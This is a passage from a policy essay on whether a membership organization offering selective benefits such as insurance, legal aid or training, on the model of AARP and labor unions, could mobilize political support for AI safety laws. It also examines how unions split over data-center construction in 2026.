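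One objection to Campbell's argument is that older people were organizing before the first monthly benefits arrived in 1940. In the mid-1930s Francis Townsend, a California doctor, built a movement of perhaps two million people around a proposed pension of $200 a month. They had no benefits to defend, though the Depression had wiped out many people's savings. The movement had faded by the 1950s, while older people's later political activity has lasted for decades, so Campbell's argument may better explain why such movements last than how they start.

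AARP still helped by giving politicians an organization to negotiate with and by telling older people quickly when their benefits were at risk. AARP says it helped people send 2.6 million messages to Congress about Social Security in 2025, but those people were writing about a program that already paid them.

Nobody receives a monthly check because of AI regulation. A law that taxed AI companies to pay displaced workers might give those workers a similar reason to defend it. An inspection law would pay no one, so its supporters could not expect it to create defenders in this way.

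### The conflict of interest

AARP lobbies on health insurance while receiving much of its income from an insurer, UnitedHealth. Chris Jacobs, a conservative health policy analyst, criticizes this arrangement in RealClearHealth's *AARP's 'Affordability' Hypocrisy* (2025). He counts $15.5 billion in royalties from 2007 to 2024 and estimates that $10.8 billion of it came from UnitedHealth. When AARP asked Congress in 2025 to extend subsidies for people who buy their own health insurance, he objected that it did not mention UnitedHealth's interest in them. He also accuses AARP of staying quiet on its website about a federal investigation of UnitedHealth's Medicare billing.

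Jacobs argues that a percentage royalty gives AARP a reason to want older people to buy more insurance at higher prices. He puts the rate at 5.95% of premiums for Medicare supplement policies, while another critic quoted in Fox Business's *'Shameful': AARP's partnership with healthcare giant faces backlash amid recent controversies* puts it at 4.95%. The 2023 average across the trust, 5.9%, is closer to Jacobs's number. But his point is weaker now that UnitedHealthcare has paid a fixed sum, because AARP no longer earns more from the company each time a member buys a policy. AARP still gains if the business does well enough to justify another large payment.

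AARP replies that a subsidiary, AARP Services, handles the licensing under separate management and has no input on policy. AARP Services also checks the quality of the Medicare products that carry AARP's name. AARP (2025) explained its position on the subsidies without reference to royalties, saying that more than five million people aged 50 to 64 had this kind of coverage and many would struggle to afford it without help.

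The separation is real but limited. AARP owns the subsidiary and appoints its board. AARP's leaders also know that health royalties covered 46% of operating expenses in 2023, so they could see what a dispute with an insurer might cost even if the insurer never put pressure on them.

AARP has supported bills that threatened its licensing income as well as bills that could increase it. It backed the 1988 act even though the act would have reduced the need for the supplementary insurance that Prudential then sold under AARP's name. The 2003 law created a market for private drug plans, and AARP soon licensed its name to one of them. The 2010 law cut payments to private plans that replace ordinary Medicare, including UnitedHealthcare's, but a 2011 report by House Republicans argued that the cuts would push people toward supplementary policies and could earn AARP more than $1 billion over ten years.

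According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, members also sued AARP over the royalties three times in four years and lost each time. Those rulings suggest that the arrangement is legal, but they can't show whether AARP would lobby differently without it.

It is hard to conclude from this evidence that UnitedHealth has captured AARP. Its money more plausibly affects which issues AARP avoids and how strongly AARP criticizes it, and outsiders can't easily detect that influence. Fuller disclosure would help, because AARP's 2023 accounts combine UnitedHealthcare's payments with those of other insurers, so members can't see how much UnitedHealthcare, the largest of them, pays.

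### Scams, classes and AI

AARP's work on AI mostly concerns harms that its members already face. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists the Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act and the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, along with discussions of AI in health care and many other bills about fraud. Such filings list the subjects of lobbying but don't give the organization's position. Still, AARP has a clear reason to care about scams, because scammers can use cloned voices to quickly steal people's retirement savings.

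AARP's fraud helpline took more than 100,000 calls in 2025. Anyone can call, so the helpline is not a selective benefit. AARP can afford to help non-members because its royalties don't depend on limiting the helpline to members, and a person it has helped may come to trust an insurance policy that carries its name.

AARP's affiliate Older Adults Technology Services also teaches older people to use technology, through a program called Senior Planet. People attended Senior Planet's classes and training more than 800,000 times in 2025, according to Hedges of the *AARP Bulletin*. That figure covers every subject, from email to AI, and includes repeat attendance by the same person.

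AARP gave the affiliate $7.4 million in 2024. Some of the money for the affiliate's AI training has come from AI companies. That year it was one of four recipients of a $2 million fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI later announced a longer partnership with it. The teachers' union accepted much larger sums from the same two companies. AARP spends nearly $2 billion a year, so it could easily replace the affiliate's share of the $2 million and has little financial reason to soften its views for the companies' sake.

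Money is therefore not the main obstacle to AARP working on the control of advanced AI. Its members pay for protection from fraud and high medical costs, and its leaders already have plenty to do on both. They might support an inspection law if someone showed them that it would reduce scams, but they would have to weigh it against dozens of other bills that need their attention.

### What an AI safety group's name could earn

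An AI safety organization would find it hard to copy AARP's licensing income. With 100,000 members and AARP's royalties of $29.85 per member, it would earn about $3 million a year. But four-fifths of those royalties, about $24 per member, come from health products, which older people buy in large amounts and keep paying for. At a 5.9% royalty rate, a member would have to spend about $400 a year on licensed products to bring in that $24. If the organization could offer only travel and shopping discounts, and earned as much per member from them as AARP does, it would get $72,000 a year.

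AARP's name also took decades to become valuable, and a new organization would have no such reputation to license. Federal rules have standardized most Medicare supplement policies since the early 1990s, so a buyer can get the same coverage from another company, sometimes for less. But UnitedHealthcare's AARP policies still sell the most.

The companies most willing to pay for an AI safety group's name might be AI companies. A chatbot maker could gain a good deal from a label showing parents that a safety organization had approved its product. The organization would then have to decide whether to criticize a company whose product it was helping to sell, which is a more direct conflict of interest than AARP's. It would do better to license its name to a bank or an identity-theft insurer, even for less money.

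## Whether members who join for benefits take political action

AARP can pay for lobbying out of royalties whether or not its members think about politics. Someone who joined an AI safety organization for its insurance might renew for ten years without ever writing to a senator. Knoke's finding that material benefits aren't associated with greater involvement suggests this would be common. How much it matters depends on what the organization needs from its members.

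### Three routes from membership to pressure

A membership organization can put pressure on politicians through its money, the membership numbers its leaders cite, and its members' own actions. If it has 100,000 members and a surplus of $20 from each, it can spend $2 million on lobbyists and advertising without members doing anything more than renewing.

The organization's president can also tell a senator that she speaks for 100,000 people. If those members were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each district would have about 230, so the number will worry only a politician who is in a very close race or represents a place where many members live. It will also mean little to a senator who suspects that the members disagree with their president or don't know what she is asking for.

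Political action here means voting with the issue in mind, writing to a legislator or going to a meeting. If 2% of 100,000 members write in a given year, they send 2,000 letters, or fewer than five per congressional district. A legislator's staff would hardly notice, unless most of the letters went to the few legislators on a committee about to vote.

There is good evidence on all of these routes, but most of it comes from unions and concerns the effects of membership as a whole. Very few studies compare people who were offered different benefits.

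### Whether politics puts people off joining

In a survey experiment in the fall of 2018, reported in *What Forms of Representation do American Workers Want?*, Hertel-Fernandez, Kimball and Kochan showed 4,203 American workers pairs of imaginary labor organizations, each with a random mix of features. Workers had to pick the one in each pair they would be more likely to join, so an average organization was chosen half the time. The table shows how much each feature changed an organization's chance of being chosen, compared with an organization that lacked it.

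| Feature | Change in chance of joining, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Portable health insurance and retirement savings | more than +16 |
| Bargaining with employers | more than +12 |
| Extra unemployment benefits | +12 |
| Training or help finding a job | about +12 |
| Discounts | about +8 |
| Legal help | +5 to +6 |
| Campaigning for workplace policies | no clear effect |
| Campaigning for pro-worker politicians | about −3 |
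| Threatening strikes | about −3 |

An organization that campaigned for candidates would therefore lose some recruits, but a good benefit would attract more than enough people to replace them. Campaigning for policies such as family leave didn't make people less likely to join. However, workers offered less in dues to organizations that campaigned for either candidates or policies, so political activity could still reduce income from dues.

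Republicans were much less keen on political activity than Democrats, although both wanted mostly the same benefits. An AI safety organization that hopes to recruit from both parties should probably be more cautious about endorsing candidates than about lobbying for a law.

Legal help did worse than discounts, which is surprising because it has kept members in VdK so well. But these workers were considering whether to join, and the value of legal help may become clearer once a colleague has needed it.

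The experiment can't show how many people would really join, because participants couldn't refuse both organizations and didn't have to pay dues. It also didn't measure what people do after joining. Stanford PACS (2024), a research center on philanthropy and civil society, found that Americans underestimate what unions do for their members' finances, and that people who learned the true figures became more interested in joining a union and in helping to organize one. This is evidence that benefits can make people want to do more than pay dues. But someone who organizes her workplace is helping to obtain the benefit itself, unlike someone who writes to a senator about AI inspections.

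### Money and votes when unions weaken

Changes in American labor law show what politics loses when a membership organization weakens. Right-to-work laws make free-riding easier by letting employees in a unionized workplace stop paying the union, even though it still has to bargain for them. In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018) studied seven states that adopted such laws between 1980 and 2016. They compared counties just inside those states with neighboring counties across the border, which had similar populations and had voted similarly before the laws passed.

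After a law passed, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to the county next door, and turnout fell by about two points. In a county with 100,000 adults, that drop in turnout is about 2,000 votes.

States that weaken unions may also pass other laws that hurt Democrats. The results held up when Feigenbaum and colleagues controlled for strict voter identification laws. When they controlled for a wider set of conservative bills, the effect on vote share was about as large as before, but the effect on turnout was smaller and much less certain. The evidence that Democrats lost vote share is therefore stronger than the evidence that turnout changed.

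Both money and personal contact seem to have contributed. Unions' share of state and local campaign contributions fell by 2.5 to 3 percentage points. In national surveys, workers outside professional and managerial jobs became 11 percentage points less likely to say that anyone had talked to them about registering or voting, while professionals and managers reported no clear change. These figures compare whole states before and after the laws, so they are weaker evidence than the county comparison.

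Feigenbaum and colleagues found no change in workers' other political activity, such as going to rallies or working for a campaign. Few people do these things, and each survey had only 1,000 to 2,000 respondents, so the surveys could easily have missed a small effect. But if the result is right, unions mainly get people to vote, which takes about an hour every two years, and have less effect on more demanding activities. An AI safety organization might do well to ask most of its members only to vote.

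The same study shows that recruiting members competes with political work for money. After Michigan passed its right-to-work law in 2012, the combined revenue of eight large unions there fell by nearly 10%, and seven of the eight spent less on politics over the next four years. Union leaders in other states described shifting staff and money toward persuading members to stay. One union with many young grocery workers promoted its cell phone discounts and help with college tuition.

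Nobody has to join an AI safety organization, so it would have to persuade people to join and stay from the start. AARP spends almost as much on recruiting and keeping members as it collects in dues. A benefit that needs constant marketing could leave little money for political work, even if members like it.

### Whether members agree with their leaders

A president who cites her organization's members has a stronger case if they share her view. Unions apparently can bring this about. Kim and Margalit (2017), in *Informed Preferences?*, surveyed more than 4,000 American workers in 12 industries about foreign trade. They rated each union's protectionism from its lobbying and public statements on trade bills. Members of more protectionist unions wanted more protection, while non-members in the same industries showed no such pattern.

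Kim and Margalit attribute only about a quarter of the union effect to people joining unions they already agree with. They reasoned that this self-selection would make members match their union most closely in right-to-work states, where paying dues is a free choice, but they found no systematic difference between those states and the rest.

Kim and Margalit's best evidence comes from the United Auto Workers, which opposed a trade agreement with South Korea for years, then endorsed it after negotiators changed the terms. In their summary for the *American Journal of Political Science* (2016), they report that union members in the auto industry became significantly less protectionist afterward, but non-members in the industry did not. The new terms were better for American car workers, so members may have been responding to the deal rather than to the union. But non-members stood to gain from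 the same terms and didn't respond, most likely because nobody told them about the changes.

This finding concerns membership and communication, not benefits, but it is still encouraging for AI safety. Most people have no settled opinion on how governments should inspect AI systems and might adopt one from an organization they trust. They have more reason to trust a union that has negotiated their pay for decades than a group they know only as a name on an insurance policy. Trust also has limits when members' own money is at stake, as AARP found when its members revolted over the cost of the 1988 Medicare law.

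Party loyalties are harder to change. In *Turning No Tides*, Hadziabdic followed workers over time in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Joining a union moved the average new member's party preference slightly to the left, but no longer changed the preferences of working-class members. These results are compatible with Kim and Margalit's, since people can take a union's advice on a trade agreement without changing how they vote.

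In 2024 the Teamsters, a large American union, released polling of its members in which Donald Trump led Kamala Harris by more than 25 points, and endorsed neither candidate. Cass, in *The data behind the Teamsters' refusal to endorse a candidate*, calls the release extraordinary and argues that unions' support for Democrats is out of step with many workers. Cass runs the economics work of a conservative think tank and has an interest in that conclusion, but the poll does show how risky it is to assume that members agree with their leaders. If the Teamsters' leaders had endorsed Harris and cited the size of the union, any senator with access to a poll could have discounted that number.

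### Paying students to march

People may act without changing their opinions if something gets them to start. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Persistent Political Engagement* with students at a university in Hong Kong, a city where tens of thousands of people marched for democratic rights every July 1. In 2017 they offered a random group of students HK$350 (about $45) to send in information from the march that would help estimate the size of the crowd. Students had to attend to earn the money, but they were paid for the information, not for protesting. Another group could earn a similar sum by reporting on subway crowds, and the rest got no offer.

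About 1% of the students without the march offer went to the 2017 march, and the offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points. Nobody got an offer in 2018, yet students who had received one the year before were about five percentage points more likely to march. For every 100 students the money brought to the first march, about 47 more went to the second than would have otherwise. Students paid to count subway passengers behaved like those who got no offer, so the money alone didn't make students more political.

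The effect lasted only where classmates had received the offer too. Bursztyn and colleagues divided the students into groups by year and subject, and varied how many in each group got the offer:

| Share of group offered payment in 2017 | Effect of the offer on marching in 2018, percentage points |
|---|---|
| About 1% | −3 |
| 50% | +3 |
| 75% | +8 |

The negative figure may be due to chance, but the trend across the groups is unlikely to be. In the groups where most students got the offer, those students were more likely to report new or closer friendships with politically active people. Those of them who planned to march in 2018 were also the most likely to turn up. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the students' political opinions had changed, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change.

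Only about 40 of the 849 students marched in 2018, so each figure is based on a few people. The students also reported their own attendance. All of them studied in one city, and the march was a familiar event whose cause many of them already knew well.

The payment is the closest thing in this research to a benefit that leads to political action, but the students had to go to the march to get it, whereas a member gets insurance by paying dues at home without meeting anyone. Training is a better candidate than insurance because an organization could invite 20 neighbors to a free class on AI scams and then take them to see their state legislator together. If the Hong Kong result applies, inviting 20 neighbors should work much better than inviting one person from each of 20 towns.

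### Dockworkers and Teamsters

Some unions have persuaded members who joined for the pay to give up wages to help strangers. In 1984, for example, members of the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) in San Francisco refused for 11 days to unload South African cargo in protest against apartheid. *In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi, 2013) compares two such unions, the ILWU on the American West Coast and the Waterside Workers Federation in Australia, with the Teamsters and the International Longshoremen's Association.

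Ahlquist and Levi explain this as a kind of exchange. Union leaders must first win the pay and conditions that members expect. Members will then go along with a political cause as part of keeping good leaders, much as shareholders might tolerate a successful chief executive's pet project. They can withdraw their consent if the contracts get worse. OnLabor's *How unions can expand their members community of fate* emphasizes that leaders also need to limit their own pay, keep members informed and let them challenge decisions.

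Over time, members may come to care about the cause for its own sake. A retired Australian dockworker told Ahlquist and Levi that he heard at a lunchtime meeting that Dutch ships were coming to Sydney to load arms for use against Indonesian rebels. He was not very political and had never heard of the rebellion, but he was shocked and joined the union's embargo. He was remembering events from many years earlier, so he may have made the change sound more sudden than it was. Survey evidence also suggests that members can come to share their union's political commitments. The ILWU opposed trade agreements such as NAFTA, although more trade means more work on the docks, and Ahlquist and Levi found its members more skeptical of such agreements than comparable members of the public.

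The Teamsters also won high pay for their members, but according to the University of Washington's *About the Book*, they and the International Longshoremen's Association discouraged political causes unrelated to members' economic interests. Delivering benefits therefore seems to give leaders permission to ask for political action, but it doesn't produce the action by itself.

With only four unions, it is hard to be sure which differences mattered. The activist unions had radical leaders early on, and dockworkers often lived near one another and met every day. They could also stop a ship by not turning up, so they could see that their action worked. Members of an AI safety organization would rarely have that experience. Those who build data centers or work at AI companies would come closest, but most members would sign letters without ever learning their effect.

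### How organizers turn members into leaders

Leaders who have permission to ask members for political action still need people to make the requests. *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), by the political scientist Hahrie Han, compares very active local chapters of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, with less active chapters in similar places. The less active chapters often relied on a few dedicated people who did everything themselves. Others concentrated on what Han calls mobilizing, sending requests to as many people as possible and letting each decide how much to do.

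The most active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing. An organizer would talk with a new volunteer about why she had come, then give her a responsibility that other volunteers depended on, such as running a meeting. Afterward they would discuss how it had gone, and the volunteer would start recruiting and coaching others. Humans in Control's volunteer teams try to do something similar. Han later ran field experiments in which people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others or attend meetings when the request came within a more personal relationship.

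This takes a lot of staff time. Suppose an organizer costs $80,000 a year and develops 40 volunteer leaders, each of whom keeps ten other members active. That makes 440 active members, at about $180 each. To make 5% of its members active, an organization with 100,000 members would need about 11 organizers, who would cost roughly $900,000, nearly half of its $2 million surplus. An email to every member costs almost nothing, but the replies would probably come from people who were already interested.

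The environmentalists and doctors had mostly joined because they cared about the association's cause or their profession. Han's work therefore shows how organizers can get willing members to do more, but not whether they could do the same with someone who joined for cheap insurance. They would at least have to start the conversation differently, perhaps with the legal case or the scam that brought that person to the organization.

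### Asking people who fear for their jobs

Levine's *American Insecurity* argues that political appeals about economic insecurity are self-defeating, because they remind people how little money or time they can spare. This is a reason to be careful about raising the fear of losing a job to AI when talking with members about political action.

Levine gave some people basic information about a political group and gave others the same information with added language about financial insecurity. Among people who faced that insecurity or might face it, those who got the added language were 24% to 45% less likely to donate, according to Hot Air's *Don't talk about those unpaid bills* (2015). They also gave 20% to 58% less money on average. Information that wasn't directly about household finances did not reduce donations, and sometimes increased them. Many of the people who faced insecurity were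 far from poor, so a lack of money can't explain all of the drop.

If an ordinary letter to 100,000 similarly insecure people brought in 2,000 donors, one that dwelt on layoffs might bring in between 1,100 and 1,520. The layoffs letter would do worse with these people than with those who were more secure.

Requests for time have a similar drawback, but retirees are an exception. In *Financial Threats and Self-Undermining Rhetoric* (2015), Levine concludes that the people who give time to these issues are either not personally affected or are affected but outside the labor force, with time to spare. This helps explain why older people are fairly easy to mobilize over Social Security. A translator who is losing work to AI is much less able to help, because she has to spend her evenings looking for more work.

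Levine's experiments tested political appeals, not benefits, and predate the current worries about AI. Their results also seem to conflict with Hansen's finding that threats attract members, possibly because farmers who joined the Farm Bureau in bad years got insurance or cheaper supplies for their dues, whereas Levine's subjects were giving money away. If so, fear of losing a job could motivate people to buy a membership that includes legal aid or training, but appealing to that fear could be a poor way to ask them for an additional donation.

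An organization could mention job loss when it describes its benefits but not when it asks for political help. A request about keeping AI under human control wouldn't remind members who joined out of fear for their jobs that they might struggle to pay rent. It would also be closer to what the organization wants from Congress, though these members would have less of a personal stake in it. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would respond.

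## Who decides what the organization asks for

Even if members would write to a senator about keeping AI under human control, somebody at the organization has to decide to ask them. That request will compete with others for staff and money. Members will want the legal aid to stay cheap, and the insurer that supplies another benefit will want its business protected.

Success against a catastrophic risk is also hard to see. Suppose an inspection law cut the chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years from 2% to 1%. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but members would notice a $10 rise in dues and not the lower risk, because there would probably have been no disaster without the law either.

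American unions faced similar pressures in 2026, when they split over data centers. Most took the side that was better for their own members' jobs.

### Work for the building trades

Data centers made up only 2.3% of American construction spending in the spring (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, 2026). But private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, fell by nearly 8% in the year to June (Mills Rodrigo, *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, 2026).

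Some local unions depend on data centers far more than the national figure suggests. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) cites union officials' estimates that data centers provide at least 40% of members' working hours in central Ohio and at least half for electricians around Washington, D.C. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200. Construction workers need a new job each time a project ends, and they count on their union to find it.

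The AI companies also support the unions' training. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI to expand apprenticeships. NABTU (2026) says the two will also work together on "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). Microsoft offers the alliance's members free AI courses, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). But NABTU's unions and their contractors already spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, so the building work probably matters much more to them than the companies' help.

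The unions have given the companies valuable political support. Levy reports that they worked against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and against ending a sales tax exemption for data centers in Virginia. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, said she struggled to win her own party's support for regulating data centers because unions backed a bill she considers weaker. In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against a moratorium. In September, five building trades unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in a new campaign group. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the group will promote standards for data centers in seven states, hoping to prevent bans.

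Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that the data centers "would still be getting built" if his members refused the work. He is probably right, since only about a third of commercial construction workers are in unions. But his argument supports taking the jobs more than it supports lobbying against a moratorium, which would stop non-union builders too. The electricians' union argued in a May appeal to members, which Bloomberg Law quotes, that bans would leave union workers with fewer jobs and slow economic growth in communities across the country.

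### Unions that want limits

National Nurses United has endorsed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause new data centers nationwide until AI safeguards are in place. The union's co-president, Jamie Brown, says hospitals are using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and replace nurses' judgment. Sara Nelson, who leads the Association of Flight Attendants, also wants a slowdown so that rules on surveillance and job loss can come first, although her union has not endorsed the bill. About half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders when he called for the pause in April, but Bloomberg Law found that only Nelson and the nurses' leader explicitly supported a slowdown.

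Public employees have a different grievance, the tax breaks given to data centers. In August, delegates of AFSCME, a large public employees' union, approved a resolution against these subsidies. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) argues that the tax breaks lose governments more revenue than the centers bring in, and says the union's affiliates should consider supporting state and local moratoriums. Taxes pay most AFSCME members' wages, so the members have about as direct an interest in data centers as the electricians do. The resolution also covers water, noise and electricity bills, but not the danger of losing control of AI.

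Public opinion was moving toward the unions that want limits. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites polling in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in July. The building trades still won the year's biggest fight in Congress. On December 1, Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for power plants and other infrastructure. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls the act a major boost to the AI boom. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) had urged members to call their representatives in support of it.

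Nelson's union and the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, whose members once refused to unload South African cargo, opposed the bill. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) reprints their letters. The dockworkers objected that the bill would let developers build data centers on public land and leave communities little power to challenge them. Yet CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* described the dispute as one between unions and clean energy companies on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other, treating the unions with the most at stake as representatives of all labor.

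### The federation in the middle

Most of these unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, which has avoided choosing between them. Its June convention resolution, *WE WANT GOOD JOBS TODAY AND TOMORROW* (2026), calls for union labor on data centers and for their owners to pay a fair share of energy and water costs, but does not mention a moratorium. It also lists eight principles for AI, on subjects such as bargaining rights, copyright and transparency, but none of the principles concerns advanced systems escaping human control.

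The federation's president, Liz Shuler, calls the choice between jobs and communities a false one. She has evidence that members agree on a good deal. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reports that 95% of the 1,200 workers in an AFL-CIO survey wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay. But Nelson thought the June resolution fell short, and the federation's caution has spread to other unions. Randi Weingarten said in May that the teachers' union, which runs its AI academy with money from AI companies, did not support a moratorium and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. One of her union's affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, had already endorsed a moratorium.

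Unions have found it easier to agree with AI safety groups on general principles. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the teachers' union and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. Other endorsers include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, Common Cause and PauseAI. This unusually broad alliance could be useful to a new organization looking for partners. But the declaration did not require any of the three labor bodies to accept less work for its members, and the eight principles the AFL-CIO adopted three months later do not include loss of control.

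### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht also expects that a popular AI safety movement would drift from its original aims. He argues that technical arguments about loss of control will not attract enough people by themselves, so a movement would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those concerns are easier to campaign on and could gradually take over the movement's agenda.

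Leicht also expects a movement's demands to go out of date. Supporters commit to specific demands and may see any change as a betrayal, but the most useful policies change with the technology. For example, a movement might have demanded rules for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or a pause at the level of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. He thinks either demand would have become basically unworkable by 2025. AI safety campaigners also have no number to justify changing their demands, in the way that road safety campaigners can cite deaths when they move from seat belts to speed limits.

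Politicians may also dismiss the movement as artificial. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes it mattered that the public opposition looked genuine. He thinks politicians care about a small group of activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters feel. If they learned that the AI safety field's donors had paid to create the group, they would stop seeing it as such a sign, and might start to doubt genuine opposition as well.

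Leicht prefers a mix of organizations that each speak for a narrow group on its own issue, such as artists on copyright. His example is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

The building trades are a difficult case for this proposal. They are a narrow group with a genuine interest in getting work, which makes them credible to senators, and they have used that credibility to fight limits on AI data center construction. This may not trouble Leicht, who doubts that a data center moratorium is good policy. But the same unions could oppose an inspection law if it delayed new data centers, and they would be just as convincing.

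### PauseAI's reply

PauseAI's leaders answered similar objections in 2026. They accept that skilled political operators could take over a movement, but they expect public concern about AI to find an outlet whether or not PauseAI exists, and they think other outlets are likely to be more hostile and less focused on catastrophe. They also say their lasting product is a large group of people who understand the risk and could support many good policies besides a pause.

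PauseAI protects itself partly through rules that forbid national chapters from contradicting its core positions and let the central body withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. Its leaders also say that the treaty is a means to an end and that they would back a better policy if one appeared.

The two protections conflict to some extent. A single, simple demand makes attempts to change it easy to notice, but that also makes it hard for leaders to change it when they should. Control over the name can stop a chapter from drifting, but not the central body. One supporter who attended the London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. Several groups with different concerns had organized the march together, so the omission may have been a courtesy to the others, but it is still the kind of compromise Leicht warned about.

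### What benefits would change

Selective benefits would help with two of Leicht's problems. People who joined for legal aid aren't attached to a particular limit on computing power, so leaders could replace an outdated demand without causing a revolt. Members would also see results in years without political progress, because the organization's lawyers would still be winning cases.

Activists with other causes might have less success capturing an organization whose members joined for insurance, but an insurer could gain influence over it, and members themselves might resist any policy that threatened the benefit. OpenAI got the electricians' union to help it against a moratorium without having to infiltrate the union. If the AI safety organization trained members to test AI systems and placed 5,000 of them in jobs at the leading AI companies, those members would have good reason to oppose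 a pause.

Membership benefits would make it harder for the organization to show that its support was genuine. A senator could point out that most of the 100,000 members had joined for the insurance, much as the Illinois Farm Bureau said of the national federation's membership. Benefits would also make it easier to update the agenda, but easier to change it for bad reasons too.

### Leaving or complaining

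In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing organization. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though shippers could use trucks instead. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain.

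A benefit organization could lose its AI safety supporters in the same way. Suppose 10,000 of its 100,000 members joined mainly for the cause and the other 90,000 for legal aid. If the leaders quietly drop the inspection law, the 10,000 can easily move to PauseAI, while the others still have legal aid as a reason to stay. If the 10,000 leave, the organization loses a tenth of its dues and nearly everyone who would have objected.

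Member unions can also gain influence by threatening to leave. If every NABTU union left the AFL-CIO, the federation could lose up to a fifth of its members. The threat is credible because large unions have left before, including the Teamsters in 2005. This may help explain why the federation has been careful about data centers, even if Shuler sincerely believes nobody has to choose.

### Elections and ballots

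Elections let members remove leaders who ignore them, as delegates did to Brian Duncan in Illinois. Elections also make it risky for leaders to spend money on a cause that most members did not join for. If the organization charges $60 in dues and spends $20 of it on politics, a challenger can promise to cut dues by a third.

Low turnout could protect the cause for a while. If 30% of the 10,000 committed members vote but only 2% of the others do, the committed members win by 3,000 votes to 1,800. They would lose that majority as soon as a dispute over dues led the other members to vote. An outsider could also overturn it by paying about $72,000 in dues for 1,201 new members who vote with the other side. Requiring a year's membership before anyone can vote would slow such a takeover, but it would also deny all new members a vote during their first year.

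Unlike an election, a ballot on a particular policy gives the organization evidence that members support that policy. If 40,000 members voted for an inspection law, a senator could no longer say that they had joined only for the insurance. But a ballot takes weeks, and AARP endorsed the 2003 drug bill only days before the vote. Members might also vote no, and the organization's opponents would quote the result for years. The organization would probably be wiser to ask members about the general aim every few years and leave the details of each bill to the staff.

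Members can vote only on proposals that reach the ballot. AFSCME's resolution on data centers came from local delegates in Pennsylvania and Oregon. The AFL-CIO's came from its executive council, which had good reason to find wording that both sides could accept.

### Rules that bind the leaders

Founders could set the aim in the charter so that an ordinary election couldn't change it. For example, the charter might reserve half of the political budget for preventing loss of control over advanced AI, and require three-quarters of the vote to change this. With an annual surplus of $2 million, that would protect $1 million a year from a nervous board or a single bad election. But members would have less say, and the founders' mistakes would be hard to correct.

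The charter's wording would matter a great deal. If it specified a limit on computing power, it would soon be out of date. If it specified only "AI safety", the board could spend everything on children's privacy, which is what Weingarten usually means by the phrase. "Keeping advanced AI under human control" would be better, though a board that wanted to do little could satisfy even that by holding an annual conference.

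Limits on gifts, such as Humans in Control's ban on money from the heads of leading AI companies, remove the most obvious way for a company to buy influence, but the group gives up money it could have used. Such a ban would have made little difference to the building trades, because they depend on AI companies for work rather than donations. A benefit organization's rule would therefore also have to cover royalties, discounts and training grants. It could also forbid any one company from supplying more than 10% of the organization's income. An organization that collected $6 million in dues and $1 million from an insurer would break that rule. Splitting the business between two insurers would bring it within the limit, but members would probably lose part of their group discount.

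The organization could also put its services in a separate company, as AARP does to keep its licensing staff out of policy, though the political leaders would still know who pays them. Separation can protect members' legal aid if the political body runs out of money or gets sued. But a more independent company is also at greater risk of ceasing to supply members, as Country Financial did in Illinois.

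A long contract would reduce both dangers. The service company could promise the political body a fixed sum each year for ten years, whatever the political body says about AI. The company would then have little power to punish criticism until the contract was close to renewal. But a new organization would have trouble getting such a promise, because a company has no reason to commit for ten years to a group that has not yet recruited members.

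## Designing a benefit organization for AI safety

The closest precedent for a benefit organization built around AI is the Freelancers Union, whose members are American writers, web designers, consultants and other self-employed people with no common employer. According to ABA Journal, labor lawyer Sara Horowitz founded it after a Manhattan law firm hired her as an independent contractor, without health insurance, a pension or paid time off.

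### Insurance without an employer

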